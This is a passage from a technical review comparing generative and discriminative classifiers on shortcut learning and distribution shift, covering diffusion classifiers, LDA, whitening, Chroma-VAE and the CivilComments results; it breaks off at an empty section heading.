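A model's resistance to attacks does not reliably predict how well it will handle other changes to images. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, so the fog result is a large exception. Even robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another, as when the adversarially trained networks' accuracy collapsed under shifted pixels.

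The score-based classifier from 2021 shows the opposite combination. It failed on every adversarial image but averaged 76.2% accuracy on damaged images, slightly above the 74.4% for a discriminative network with similar training. Its advantage came from images with added noise, which resemble the ones a diffusion model trains on. When those images are excluded from the average, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network scored 80.2%.

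None of these tests includes a spurious correlation, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The concern that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues raised about bright pixels in MNIST also applies to backgrounds. An attacker who can change each colour value by 8/255 can't turn a forest into a lake, so a bird classifier that relied entirely on the background could be very robust to attacks, as long as small changes to the image didn't alter which background it recognised. Adversarial training might even lead it to use the background, if the bird's features were easier for an attacker to disturb. A classifier could also ignore the background completely and still misclassify the bird after a tiny perturbation.

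## Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers trained from scratch on shifted data

Text-to-image classifiers had trained on far more data than many of the classifiers they were compared with, and adversarial attacks don't test reliance on spurious correlations. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues tested resistance to shortcuts more directly. They trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data, then measured accuracy where a shortcut stopped working or the data came from a new source. The generative classifiers did better on all five datasets. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the generative objective, because some of the discriminative models were weak and the gap was small on some datasets.

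### Five datasets and no knowledge of the shift

The researchers used four sets of images and one of text:

- Waterbirds pairs each type of bird with a usual background, and the test set breaks the pairing.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. Gender is the shortcut, because very few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the task is to find tumours. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, which may prepare its slides differently.
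- FMoW contains satellite images, and the task is to identify how people use a building or piece of land. The test images come from later years, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.
- CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to spot toxic ones. Mentions of a demographic group are the shortcut.

Developers seldom know how their data will change. Li and colleagues therefore chose training settings and stopping points by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, giving each class equal weight, and never looked at worst-group accuracy. This rule is stricter than that of many methods for avoiding shortcuts, which need no group labels in training but use them to choose the final model. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, collected published results for one such method, Just Train Twice. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% when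 researchers used group labels to choose the model and 40.6% when they did not.

For images, the generative classifier was a diffusion model with 395 million parameters and the default settings for image generation. It chose the label with the lowest denoising error, as the text-to-image classifiers do. With two labels and 100 noise samples for each, classifying one image took 200 runs of the network, and Li and colleagues say such classifiers require too much computation to be practical. For text, they trained an autoregressive model on comments that each began with a special symbol for the label. This model needs one pass per label to classify a comment.

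The discriminative baselines for images were ResNets of three sizes, each with 16 combinations of training settings. For text, the baseline was a transformer that reads the whole comment before predicting a label. Li and colleagues trained these networks in the standard way and with three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased, and uses it to decide which examples a second network should concentrate on.
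- Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first one found hard.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) normally retrains a network on data in which all groups are equally common. Without group labels, it could only balance the classes.

The table gives accuracy under the shift, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
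|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% (88.8%) | 50.5% (92.4%) | 78.3% (95.2%) | 27.5% (51.1%) | 53.3% (90.6%) |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% (86.4%) | 34.0% (90.8%) | 66.3% (90.5%) | 31.0% (49.6%) | 49.4% (87.9%) |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% (88.1%) | 42.1% (91.9%) | 65.8% (88.1%) | 31.8% (52.1%) | 55.6% (89.2%) |
| DFR with balanced classes | 31.6% (90.8%) | 68.9% (94.1%) | 78.3% (95.2%) | 26.1% (39.3%) | 58.1% (90.1%) |
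| Generative | 79.4% (96.8%) | 69.4% (91.2%) | 90.8% (98.3%) | 35.8% (62.8%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

The generative classifier beat standard training by 8 to 47 percentage points. Its lead over the best discriminative method on each dataset was 46.5 points on Waterbirds and 12.5 on Camelyon17, but only 4.0 on FMoW, 3.3 on CivilComments and 0.5 on CelebA. On CelebA, balancing the classes alone produced almost all of the improvement and also gave higher in-distribution accuracy.

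On CivilComments, the generative classifier's average accuracy was 10.8 points below that of standard training. Some of its worst-group gain may come from accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so a classifier that labels more of them toxic usually loses average accuracy but catches more of the toxic comments about a particular group. The result may also depend on the set-up, since *Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on the same dataset.

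### Effective robustness

Li and colleagues checked for effective robustness by plotting each training run's accuracy under the shift against its in-distribution accuracy. Discriminative models tend to fall along a line in such a plot, and a model above the line has effective robustness.

The generative classifiers were above the line on CelebA and CivilComments. They may also have been above it on Camelyon17, but the discriminative results were too noisy to tell. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were further along the same line as the discriminative models.

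The largest gap in the table, on Waterbirds, is therefore roughly what one would expect from any model with such high in-distribution accuracy, so it is not a case of effective robustness. The discriminative models were also poor on this dataset. In the training mix, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background, so a classifier that used only the background, and always recognised it, would be right 95% of the time in-distribution. None of the discriminative methods got above 90.8%, so they had not fully learned even the shortcut. Learning visual features from 4,795 images is difficult, and the diffusion model apparently made better use of them. That is a real advantage, but it resembles the faster learning that Ng and Jordan found in naive Bayes more than a special resistance to shortcuts.

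Li and colleagues also found effective robustness on two more datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test images show different subtypes of the classes seen in training. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. They took the discriminative results for these datasets from earlier work, which included networks trained with stronger data augmentation and adversarial training. On the five main datasets, each diffusion model's points came from successive stages of a single training run, so they are not independent.

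### Testing possible causes

Li and colleagues first tested their explanation that a shortcut soon leaves a discriminative model with little to learn from most examples. On CivilComments, they measured each example's gradient norm, which is how strongly it pushes the model's parameters to change. They used toxic comments about Black people as the minority group.

In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar and rose slightly. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show what the generative model was learning. A generative model can always make a particular comment a little more probable, so its gradient would stay large even if it learned only about spelling or word order. As the flow models showed, most of an input's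 likelihood is unrelated to its label.

A second possible cause is that learning to model text gives a network better features, however it classifies. To test this, Li and colleagues moved the label symbol from the start of each comment to the end. The network then learned p(x) and p(y|x) together, which makes it a pseudo-generative classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same network trained only to predict the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. In this test, modelling the text therefore helped only when the model learned how the text depends on the label and used that to classify.

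This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, because all three models had the same architecture and number of parameters. The architecture also matters a lot. A discriminative model scored 53.3% in the main table but 35.7% here, after a change from a network that processes the whole comment at once to one that processes it from left to right. This 17.6-point drop is about twice the generative classifier's lead over standard training in the main table.

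The image comparisons are less closely matched. The diffusion model had about 15 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but moving to ResNet-152 did not. This makes size an unlikely explanation, though even ResNet-152 is several times smaller than the diffusion model and has a different design. On text, the generative model was smaller, with 42 million parameters compared with the discriminative model's 67 million.

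The diffusion models also relied partly on pretraining, because they worked on compressed codes from an encoder trained on other photographs. Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with principal component analysis, a simple statistical method that reduced each 8×8-pixel patch to four numbers using only the dataset in question. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and CelebA also improved. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The researchers concluded that the pretrained encoder had no consistent effect across datasets. On Waterbirds, it seems to account for 17.7 points of the diffusion model's 47.2-point lead over standard training.

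They also gave the discriminative model an advantage by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. On CelebA, this improved the discriminative model but did not bring it up to the generative classifier's trend. They described this comparison as preliminary and did not report it for the other datasets.

If modelling the input well protects a classifier, better generative models should be more robust, and some of the evidence supports this. On CelebA, accuracy rose as the diffusion model's error on held-out images fell, and on Waterbirds, overfitting worsened both accuracy and held-out error. Larger generative models also did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and under the shift. But on Camelyon17, a small diffusion model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting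 on limited data. A larger model might also learn more about how the three training hospitals prepare their slides, but they did not test this.

The quality of generated images was a poor guide to accuracy. The CelebA model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its faces still had obvious flaws. Classification depends only on which label makes an image more probable, so a model can rank the labels correctly even if it gives real images a low probability under all of them. The generated faces were still useful for checking what the model had learned. From the same random noise, later versions of the model were more likely to generate a blond man, which suggests they had learned a weaker link between hair colour and gender.

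### A shortcut among Gaussian features

To study the preference for core features more closely, Li and colleagues used an artificial problem in which both classifiers draw a straight boundary. The label y is either +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a bell curve centred on y, with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals yB with probability ρ and −yB otherwise, so B is its scale and ρ its reliability.
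- About a thousand noise features follow bell curves centred on zero, whatever the label.

In the main version, σ is 0.15 and ρ is 0.9, so the core feature alone is enough to classify almost every example correctly, while the shortcut is wrong for one example in ten. As in Waterbirds, these examples form the minority groups.

The discriminative classifier was logistic regression. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, it converges to the one with the widest margin. The generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which describes each class by a bell curve in many dimensions. The two curves have different centres, μ₊ and μ₋, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. LDA gives the features the weights

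w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A feature therefore counts for more if its average differs between the classes, and for less if it varies a lot within each class.

The two classifiers had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA did much better on the minority groups, where it was about as accurate as on the majority. With as few as 16 training examples, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression gave it considerable weight until there were thousands of examples. But when the researchers raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority groups.

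They then varied the scale of the shortcut and the size of the noise, using 32 training examples, and mapped which classifier won. They call these maps generalization phase diagrams, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Three outcomes were common:

| Conditions | Better in-distribution | Better under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Large noise features | Generative | Generative |
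| Small noise features | Discriminative | Discriminative |
| Moderate noise, strong shortcut | Discriminative | Generative |

The remaining combination, in which the generative classifier wins only in-distribution, was very rare.

Noise features let logistic regression memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. Only about three of the 32 examples have a misleading shortcut. With a thousand noise features, the classifier can usually find some combination that happens to pick out those three, and use the shortcut for the other 29. If the noise features are too small to help much, it relies more on the core feature.

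Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region of the same map where the generative classifier wins on both measures. They place CelebA and CivilComments in the region where it wins only under the shift, and Camelyon17 on the border between the two. But they assigned each dataset by its results, because nobody knows how to measure B or the size of the noise in a set of photographs. Developers therefore can't yet use the map to choose a kind of classifier in advance.

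### A preference for consistency

The paper's formulas also give the weights that LDA would learn with unlimited data, which the paper does not work out. The noise features have the same average in both classes, so their weight is zero. The core feature's average differs by 2 between the classes, and its variance within a class is σ². The shortcut's average differs by 2B(2ρ − 1), and its variance is 4B²ρ(1 − ρ). Dividing each difference by its variance gives the weights, and their ratio is

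shortcut weight / core weight = σ²(2ρ − 1) / (4Bρ(1 − ρ))

With B = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut gets 2.22σ² times the core feature's weight. That factor is 0.05 when σ is 0.15 and 0.8 when σ is 0.6.

In a typical minority example, the core feature equals y and the shortcut equals −yB. LDA gets it wrong if the shortcut outweighs the core feature, which happens when

σ²(2ρ − 1) / (4ρ(1 − ρ)) > 1

The scale B has dropped out, so once LDA has enough data, it is affected by how reliable the shortcut is but not by how conspicuous it is. With σ at 0.15, the prediction for the typical minority example flips once ρ passes about 0.994. With σ at 0.6, it flips at about 0.918.

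Accuracy on minority examples can drop sharply even before that point. With σ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.9, LDA would label 63% of them correctly, while a classifier that used only the core feature would get 95%. LDA would still be slightly more accurate in-distribution, at 96.2% versus 95.2%, so a developer who chose between the two by in-distribution accuracy would pick LDA, which depends on the shortcut.

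LDA therefore favours whichever feature is most consistent within each class, which may not be the intended one. Li and colleagues consider this helpful because they expect core features to be the most consistent. That expectation is reasonable for a clear photograph of a bird, but less so if the core feature is hard to observe, as with a blurred bird, or if the training data contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut. As ρ approaches 1, the shortcut's variance within each class shrinks to zero and its weight grows without limit.

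### Does the Gaussian result need a generative model?

With unlimited data, logistic regression would depend on the shortcut less than LDA does. The correct log-odds for this problem are

log [p(y = +1|x) / p(y = −1|x)] = 2x_core/σ² + (x_shortcut/B) log(ρ/(1 − ρ))

Logistic regression can represent this formula exactly. The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's would be 0.025 at σ = 0.15 and 0.40 at σ = 0.6, about half of LDA's ratios. LDA gives the shortcut too much weight because it fits a bell curve to a feature with only two values.

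LDA's advantage in the experiments must therefore come from how the two methods use limited data. With σ at 0.15, the core feature indicates the wrong class in fewer than one in ten billion examples, so a realistic training set is always separable. Logistic regression then maximizes the margin instead of estimating the correct probabilities. This is consistent with Ng and Jordan's result that the generative classifier can learn faster even when the discriminative one would have lower error with unlimited data.

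A discriminative classifier can get much the same benefit from a change to its inputs. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied almost the same artificial problem, but with some random variation in the shortcut. A maximum-margin classifier relies more on features with a large scale, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to separate many examples. Whitening removes this bias by transforming the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

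The researchers proved that, with many examples and even more noise features, a widest-margin classifier on whitened data relies mostly on the core feature. In the notation above, the ratio of its weights is

shortcut weight / core weight = σ²(2ρ − 1) / (B(1 + σ² − (2ρ − 1)²))

The LDA formula gives exactly the same ratio for their data, 0.047 with B = 1, σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.9. In this linear problem, then, dividing by the covariance can provide all the protection, without classifying by p(x|y). Kasa and colleagues raise the related objection that the experiment changes the method of estimation along with the objective, because LDA has a ready-made formula that suits bell-curve data, while logistic regression finds its weights step by step.

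Whitening also helped on real images. Holstege and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then fitted a new linear classifier to its features. Whitening the features before fitting raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points, without any group labels. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. The researchers suggest that negation may not be the kind of simple, large-scale feature that whitening suppresses.

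This weakens the Gaussian example as evidence that generative modelling causes the difference. It doesn't explain the results for deep generative classifiers, which have no single covariance matrix to divide by.

### Waterbirds scores with pretrained networks

Li and colleagues compared models trained from scratch to isolate the effect of the objective. Discriminative classifiers score much higher when they start from a pretrained network, as someone who wants a good bird classifier would do. Luo and colleagues compared methods that fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the diffusion classifier for comparison.

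| Classifier | Pretraining | Use of group labels | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | Image encoder only | None | 79.4% |
| Standard training | ImageNet | None | 73.2% |
| MaskTune | ImageNet | None | 86.4% |
| SAGE | ImageNet | None | 89.5% |
| Just Train Twice | ImageNet | To choose the model | 86.7% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | ImageNet | To choose the model | 92.3% |
| Group DRO | ImageNet | In training | 89.9% |
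| DFR | ImageNet | In training | 92.9% |
| Linear classifier | DINOv2 | None | 92.8% |
| A² | DINOv2 | None | 95.3% |
| iFAM | DINOv2 | None | 96.1% |
| DFR | DINOv2 | In training | 96.4% |

MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network further to make it use other cues. SAGE uses Stable Diffusion to generate extra training images of rare combinations, but a discriminative network does the classifying. A² uses a small network to decide where to look and a large one to describe what is there, and iFAM learns where to look from the Waterbirds images themselves.

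The diffusion classifier did better than a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training, even though it learned from only 4,795 bird pictures. It was well behind the best pretrained methods, including several that used no group labels, and a plain linear classifier on DINOv2 features beat it by more than 13 points. With the simpler encoder, the diffusion classifier scored 61.7%, which is below the ResNet-50's score.

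The comparison is unfair to the diffusion classifier, because the other models were trained on over a million more images. Li and colleagues did not test a generative classifier with equivalent pretraining, so it is unclear whether combining the two approaches would help further. The tests with altered backgrounds by Fathi and colleagues are not encouraging, since the pretrained Stable Diffusion classifier lost more accuracy than OpenCLIP. Pretraining does not fully solve the problem for discriminative models either. In tests by Rammohan and colleagues, an OpenCLIP model not trained on Waterbirds scored only 46.9% on its worst group.

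Small differences between these scores mean little, because the scores depend heavily on how researchers train and choose their models. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) selected most of their models by ordinary validation accuracy, close to the rule that Li and colleagues followed. Standard training then reached 74.9%, Group DRO 82.2% and DFR 90.7%. Automatic Feature Reweighting reached 78.6% in their tests, but 68.6% in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026). That paper cites a published figure of 90.4% for the method, though its own version refitted only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training set-up.

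A high score may also depend on other regularities in Waterbirds. The birds are usually near the centre of the picture, and when Rammohan and colleagues tested on off-centre birds, iFAM lost 18.2 points and A² lost 10.6. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group changed, with one method's accuracy falling by about 34.7%.

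The most severe test removes every exception from the training data, so that all waterbirds appear on water and all landbirds on land. When Roder and Schweighofer did this, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with standard training and to 15.1% with DFR, which had no unusual combinations left to rebalance. Their own method, which cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds, still reached about 92%. It succeeded because people had marked the bird and the background in 287 images, information that the species labels do not contain. Li and colleagues did not run this test on a generative classifier. The LDA calculation suggests it would be hard, because the background in such data is at least as consistent as the bird.

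## Studies in which generative classifiers took the shortcut

Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on all five of their shifted datasets, but two other groups found that generative classifiers can take a shortcut at least as readily. The results differ most on the CivilComments toxicity task, where both sides trained similar models on the same data. Some of the difference may come from how each classifier accounts for how rare toxic comments are, which has little to do with shortcuts.

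### A blue patch on blond hair

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested several VAE-based classifiers on two tasks, each with a conspicuous shortcut. The first was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the colour agreed with it 90% of the time. The second task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. In training, a small blue patch appeared on 90% of the pictures of blond people and on none of the pictures of other people. Each task also had an additional test set that reversed the shortcut.

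They built three kinds of VAE classifier:

- The joint version trained a VAE and a label classifier together, and the classifier used the VAE's code as its input.
- The two-stage version trained the VAE without labels, then fitted a classifier to its codes.
- The class-conditional version was a generative classifier in the strict sense, which modelled p(x|y). The paper gives results for it only on the hair task.

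The table gives accuracy. Chroma-VAE is the researchers' own method, and the last row shows a network trained on images without the shortcut.

| Model | Digits, usual colours | Digits, colours reversed | Hair, patch on blond people | Hair, no patch | Hair, patch on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.8% | 17.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Joint VAE classifier | 89.0% | 13.2% | 99.7% | 89.5% | 4.7% |
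| Two-stage VAE classifier | 89.7% | 11.4% | 99.6% | 91.5% | 9.9% |
| Class-conditional VAE | not given | not given | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Trained without the shortcut | 60.8% | 65.6% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

All three VAE classifiers failed about as badly as the ordinary network when the shortcut reversed. The two-stage version is the most informative because its VAE was trained without labels and needed both colour and shape to reconstruct a picture. The classifier fitted to its codes still relied on colour. Learning the core feature, shape, therefore gives little protection if a discriminative step then selects which features to use.

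That argument does not cover the class-conditional VAE, which had no discriminative step. Its failure on the reversed patch was partly unavoidable. No one with dark hair had a patch in training, so even an exact model of the training data would assign such a picture zero probability under "not blond" and classify it as "blond". But the class-conditional VAE also scored only 61.2% on pictures with no patch, compared with 90.9% for the ordinary network. It seems to have modeled hair poorly as well as relied on the shortcut, so we can infer less from this result about stronger generative models.

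### Confining the shortcut to part of the code

Yang and colleagues noticed that a network needs very little room to store a shortcut of this kind. They trained a decoder to rebuild the pictures from the hidden layer of an ordinary network that had learned the hair task. The decoder reproduced the blue patch sharply, but the faces of people with a patch all looked much the same. The smaller the hidden layer was, the more the network focused on the patch.

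Chroma-VAE makes use of this preference in three steps:

1. Divide the VAE's code into two parts, z₁ and z₂.
2. Train the VAE to rebuild each image from both parts, while a classifier learns to predict the label from z₁ alone.
3. Freeze the VAE, discard that classifier and train a new one on z₂.

The loss in the second step is

loss = −[ELBO(x) + λ log p(y|z₁)]

where ELBO is the VAE's usual lower bound on log p(x), and λ stops the label term from being negligible beside it. The shortcut ends up in z₁ because it is the most compact way to predict the label. The decoder already receives it from there, so z₂ has little reason to store it again and can hold the rest of the image.

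For the coloured digits, z₁ had 8 of the 32 numbers in the code. A classifier using z₁ got 14.5% of the reversed digits right, and one using z₂ got 72.4%, close to the 75% that the digit alone allows. The researchers also kept one part of a code and filled the other with random numbers. The decoder drew various digits in the original colour when they kept z₁, and the original digit in either colour when they kept z₂.

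Chroma-VAE beat even the network trained on black-and-white digits, but probably not because of the VAE. Its final classifier on this task used nearest neighbours, and averaging over many neighbours should be less affected by randomly flipped labels than a neural network is.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on harder tasks, with average accuracy in brackets. In the first three tasks, the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

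| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary network | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 29.4% (64.2%) | 28.3% (65.3%) | 54.4% (82.0%) |
| Attractiveness | Smiling | 21.5% (62.5%) | 30.0% (64.7%) | 53.1% (66.9%) |
| Coat or dress | A digit next to it | 0.6% (50.4%) | 0.8% (50.6%) | 73.8% (78.5%) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Traces of the X-ray machine | 10.3% (85.0%) | 52.3% (64.2%) | 57.8% (59.9%) |

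Just Train Twice needs training examples that don't fit the shortcut, so it hardly helped on the first three tasks. Chroma-VAE improved results on all three without anyone marking the relevant part of the image, which the background-swapping method of Roder and Schweighofer had required. But when every training example fits the shortcut, the labels don't indicate which cue is the intended one. Chroma-VAE assumes that the shortcut takes less room to represent, so it would presumably discard the core feature if that were simpler.

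On the X-rays, Chroma-VAE treated the groups almost equally, but only because it recognised pneumonia little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE, which modelled X-rays too poorly to keep some of the useful detail. They also expect trouble when the shortcut is an entire background, as in Waterbirds, because it may hold too much information to fit into a small z₁. Making z₁ larger is risky, since on the coloured digits a larger z₁ encoded the digit as well as its colour.

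Chroma-VAE uses a discriminative classifier for its final decision. A generative model helped separate the shortcut from the rest of the image, but none of the improvement came from classifying by p(x|y).

### Synthetic brain scans

In *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?*, which they describe as an initial investigation, Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) found that a diffusion classifier took the shortcut in synthetic brain scans. However, in their 2025 comparison of text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues cite this study, along with Li and colleagues, as finding that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

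Synthetic scans let researchers know exactly what the shortcut is. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* describes SimBA, a tool that makes synthetic brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. One deformation changes the brain's overall shape to represent a particular person. Two others each change a small region, one to represent a disease and the other a source of bias. All three deformations stay within the range found in real people.

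If Stanley and colleagues used images like these, the shortcut and the disease were changes of the same kind, and neither would dominate the likelihood. Yang and colleagues' shortcut, by contrast, was a solid blue patch that never appeared in one of the classes. Brains deformed from a single template are also much easier to model than photographs of people, so the result may not carry over to less uniform images.

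### Two networks of nearly equal size

The most controlled evidence against generative classifiers comes from a 2026 workshop paper by Kasa and colleagues. Their artificial data have the same three kinds of feature as Li and colleagues' data, and the shortcut again agrees with the label 90% of the time. They trained two networks on these data with the same width, depth and optimizer. The discriminative network was a plain feed-forward network with 17,410 parameters. The generative network was a MADE with 18,440 parameters, an autoregressive network that models each feature with a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the label and the preceding features.

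The discriminative network learned an almost straight boundary that followed the core feature, while the MADE learned a curved one that favoured the majority groups. The MADE did worse overall and on the worst group at every training set size. Adding noise features barely affected the discriminative network but brought the MADE close to random guessing. With many noise features, the MADE had 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network had 25,346, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap.

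Kasa and colleagues then repeated the test with two small transformers of the same design. One took in all the features at once and predicted the label, and the other predicted the features in order. The discriminative transformer again had the higher worst-group accuracy. The two models also differed in what each feature could attend to, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective slightly less well.

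Their explanation is that a generative model learns the shortcut as part of each class, so it assigns a low likelihood to an example that breaks the pattern. But the classifier compares likelihoods across labels, so it makes an error only if the likelihood falls further under the correct label than under the wrong one.

The choice of bell curves probably contributes to that, as it did with LDA. Suppose the shortcut takes values near +1 or −1. For examples labelled +1, it is near +1 in 90% of cases and near −1 in the other 10%, so its distribution has two humps. A single bell curve can't represent this. The best it can do is a centre of 0.8 and a variance of at least 0.36. If the values vary little around +1 and −1, a shortcut of +1 then counts as

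2 × 0.8 / 0.36 = 4.4 nats

of evidence for the label +1, or odds of about 85 to 1. The training data justify odds of only 9 to 1. Both generative models in these experiments used single bell curves, so matching their size to the discriminative models did not remove this handicap.

However, bell curves can't be the whole explanation. At its best possible fit, the MADE would have had a straight boundary, because the curves for the two labels would have had equal widths. Noise features would have made no difference, since their distribution is the same under both labels. The curved boundary and the collapse under noise suggest that the network was far from that fit. Kasa and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out data no longer improved, which could be too early for a model that is still learning a density. A useful follow-up would give the MADE two bell curves per feature and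 stop training when held-out likelihood no longer improves.

The main version of the experiment also had only two noise features, while Li and colleagues used about a thousand. Their map predicts that a discriminative model should do better when noise is weak, but it does not predict that more noise would hurt the generative model most.

Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, found a similar sensitivity in LDA. LDA needed fewer examples than logistic regression on clean, normally distributed data. But when they replaced a few training examples with extreme values, logistic regression was usually more accurate, because the outliers distorted LDA's estimate of how the features vary. A generative classifier can therefore lose its advantage when the data depart from its assumptions, even without a shortcut.

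### Film reviews in slang and Shakespearean English

Kasa and colleagues tested the same idea on language with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, rewrite the sentences as "Gen Z" slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. The share of positive sentences turned into slang, and of negative ones turned into Shakespearean English, ranged from 50% to 90%. The discriminative classifier was BERT, which processes a whole text at once. The generative one was GPT-2, which predicted the text that followed a label placed at the start.

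At 90/10, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both models had learned to predict sentiment from style, GPT-2 more so. GPT-2 did worse at every proportion tested, but at 50/50 style carries no information about the label, so any gap there must have another cause. The gap widened as the shortcut became more reliable, which is better evidence that GPT-2 relied on it more.

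The paper reports that both models were about 90% accurate overall and that the test sentences had random styles, but these claims are inconsistent. Random styles would make the four combinations of style and sentiment about equally common, so a model that fails completely on one of them couldn't exceed 75%, and BERT couldn't exceed about 82%. A test set with the 90/10 mix would explain the reported accuracy, because a model that used only style would score exactly 90% on it. This is an inference from the published figures, and it affects the overall accuracy more than the worst-group comparison.

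BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues use this experiment to check whether the pattern appears in common models. They base the causal claim on the artificial data.

### Opposite results on CivilComments

On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues trained three sizes of each model from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets. The two pseudo-generative models were a GPT-2 with the label at the end and a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the words on both sides.

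| Model | Small (3.3 million parameters) | Medium (30.3 million) | Large (120.4 million) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% (91.6%) | 43.3% (91.7%) | 42.2% (91.9%) | 44.8% (93.0%) |
| GPT-2, generative | 0% (88.6%) | 27.1% (89.7%) | 36.7% (90.0%) | 32.8% (88.3%) |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 3.8% (89.3%) | 52.9% (91.6%) | 54.0% (92.1%) | 40.6% (92.5%) |
| Masked model, pseudo-generative | 0% (88.6%) | 48.3% (92.3%) | 44.2% (92.1%) | 50.0% (92.5%) |

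The generative model scored lower than BERT at every size. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on this dataset, where their generative classifier scored 61.4% and standard discriminative training scored 53.3%.

The most dramatic figure, the zero for the small generative model, probably doesn't show shortcut use at all. Its scores match those of a model that answers "not toxic" to everything. If 88.6% of the comments are not toxic, such a model has an accuracy of 88.6%. It also scores zero on every group of toxic comments, whatever demographic group they mention. The paper reports a third score, weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results by how common the labels are. For a constant answer this would be

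0.886 × (2 × 0.886 × 1) / (0.886 + 1) = 0.83

and the paper reports 0.833. The small masked model has the same three scores. This reading is an inference, and counting how many comments the small model labelled toxic would settle it. If there were none, the row shows only that the model had failed to learn the task.

That failure is unsurprising given the earlier comparison by Kasa and colleagues, in which the discriminative encoder was the only one-layer model that kept improving as the data grew. A very small network that has to predict the words of a comment may have little capacity left for predicting the label.

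The way researchers choose a model can also hide or expose this kind of failure. Kasa and colleagues kept the versions with the best weighted F1 on held-out data, though a model that always gives the same answer still scores 0.833 on that measure. Li and colleagues chose by accuracy with equal weight on each class, which would give the same model 50%. Their rule favours models that catch toxic comments, and a classifier that rarely labels comments toxic has its worst group among those comments.

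### Allowing for rare labels

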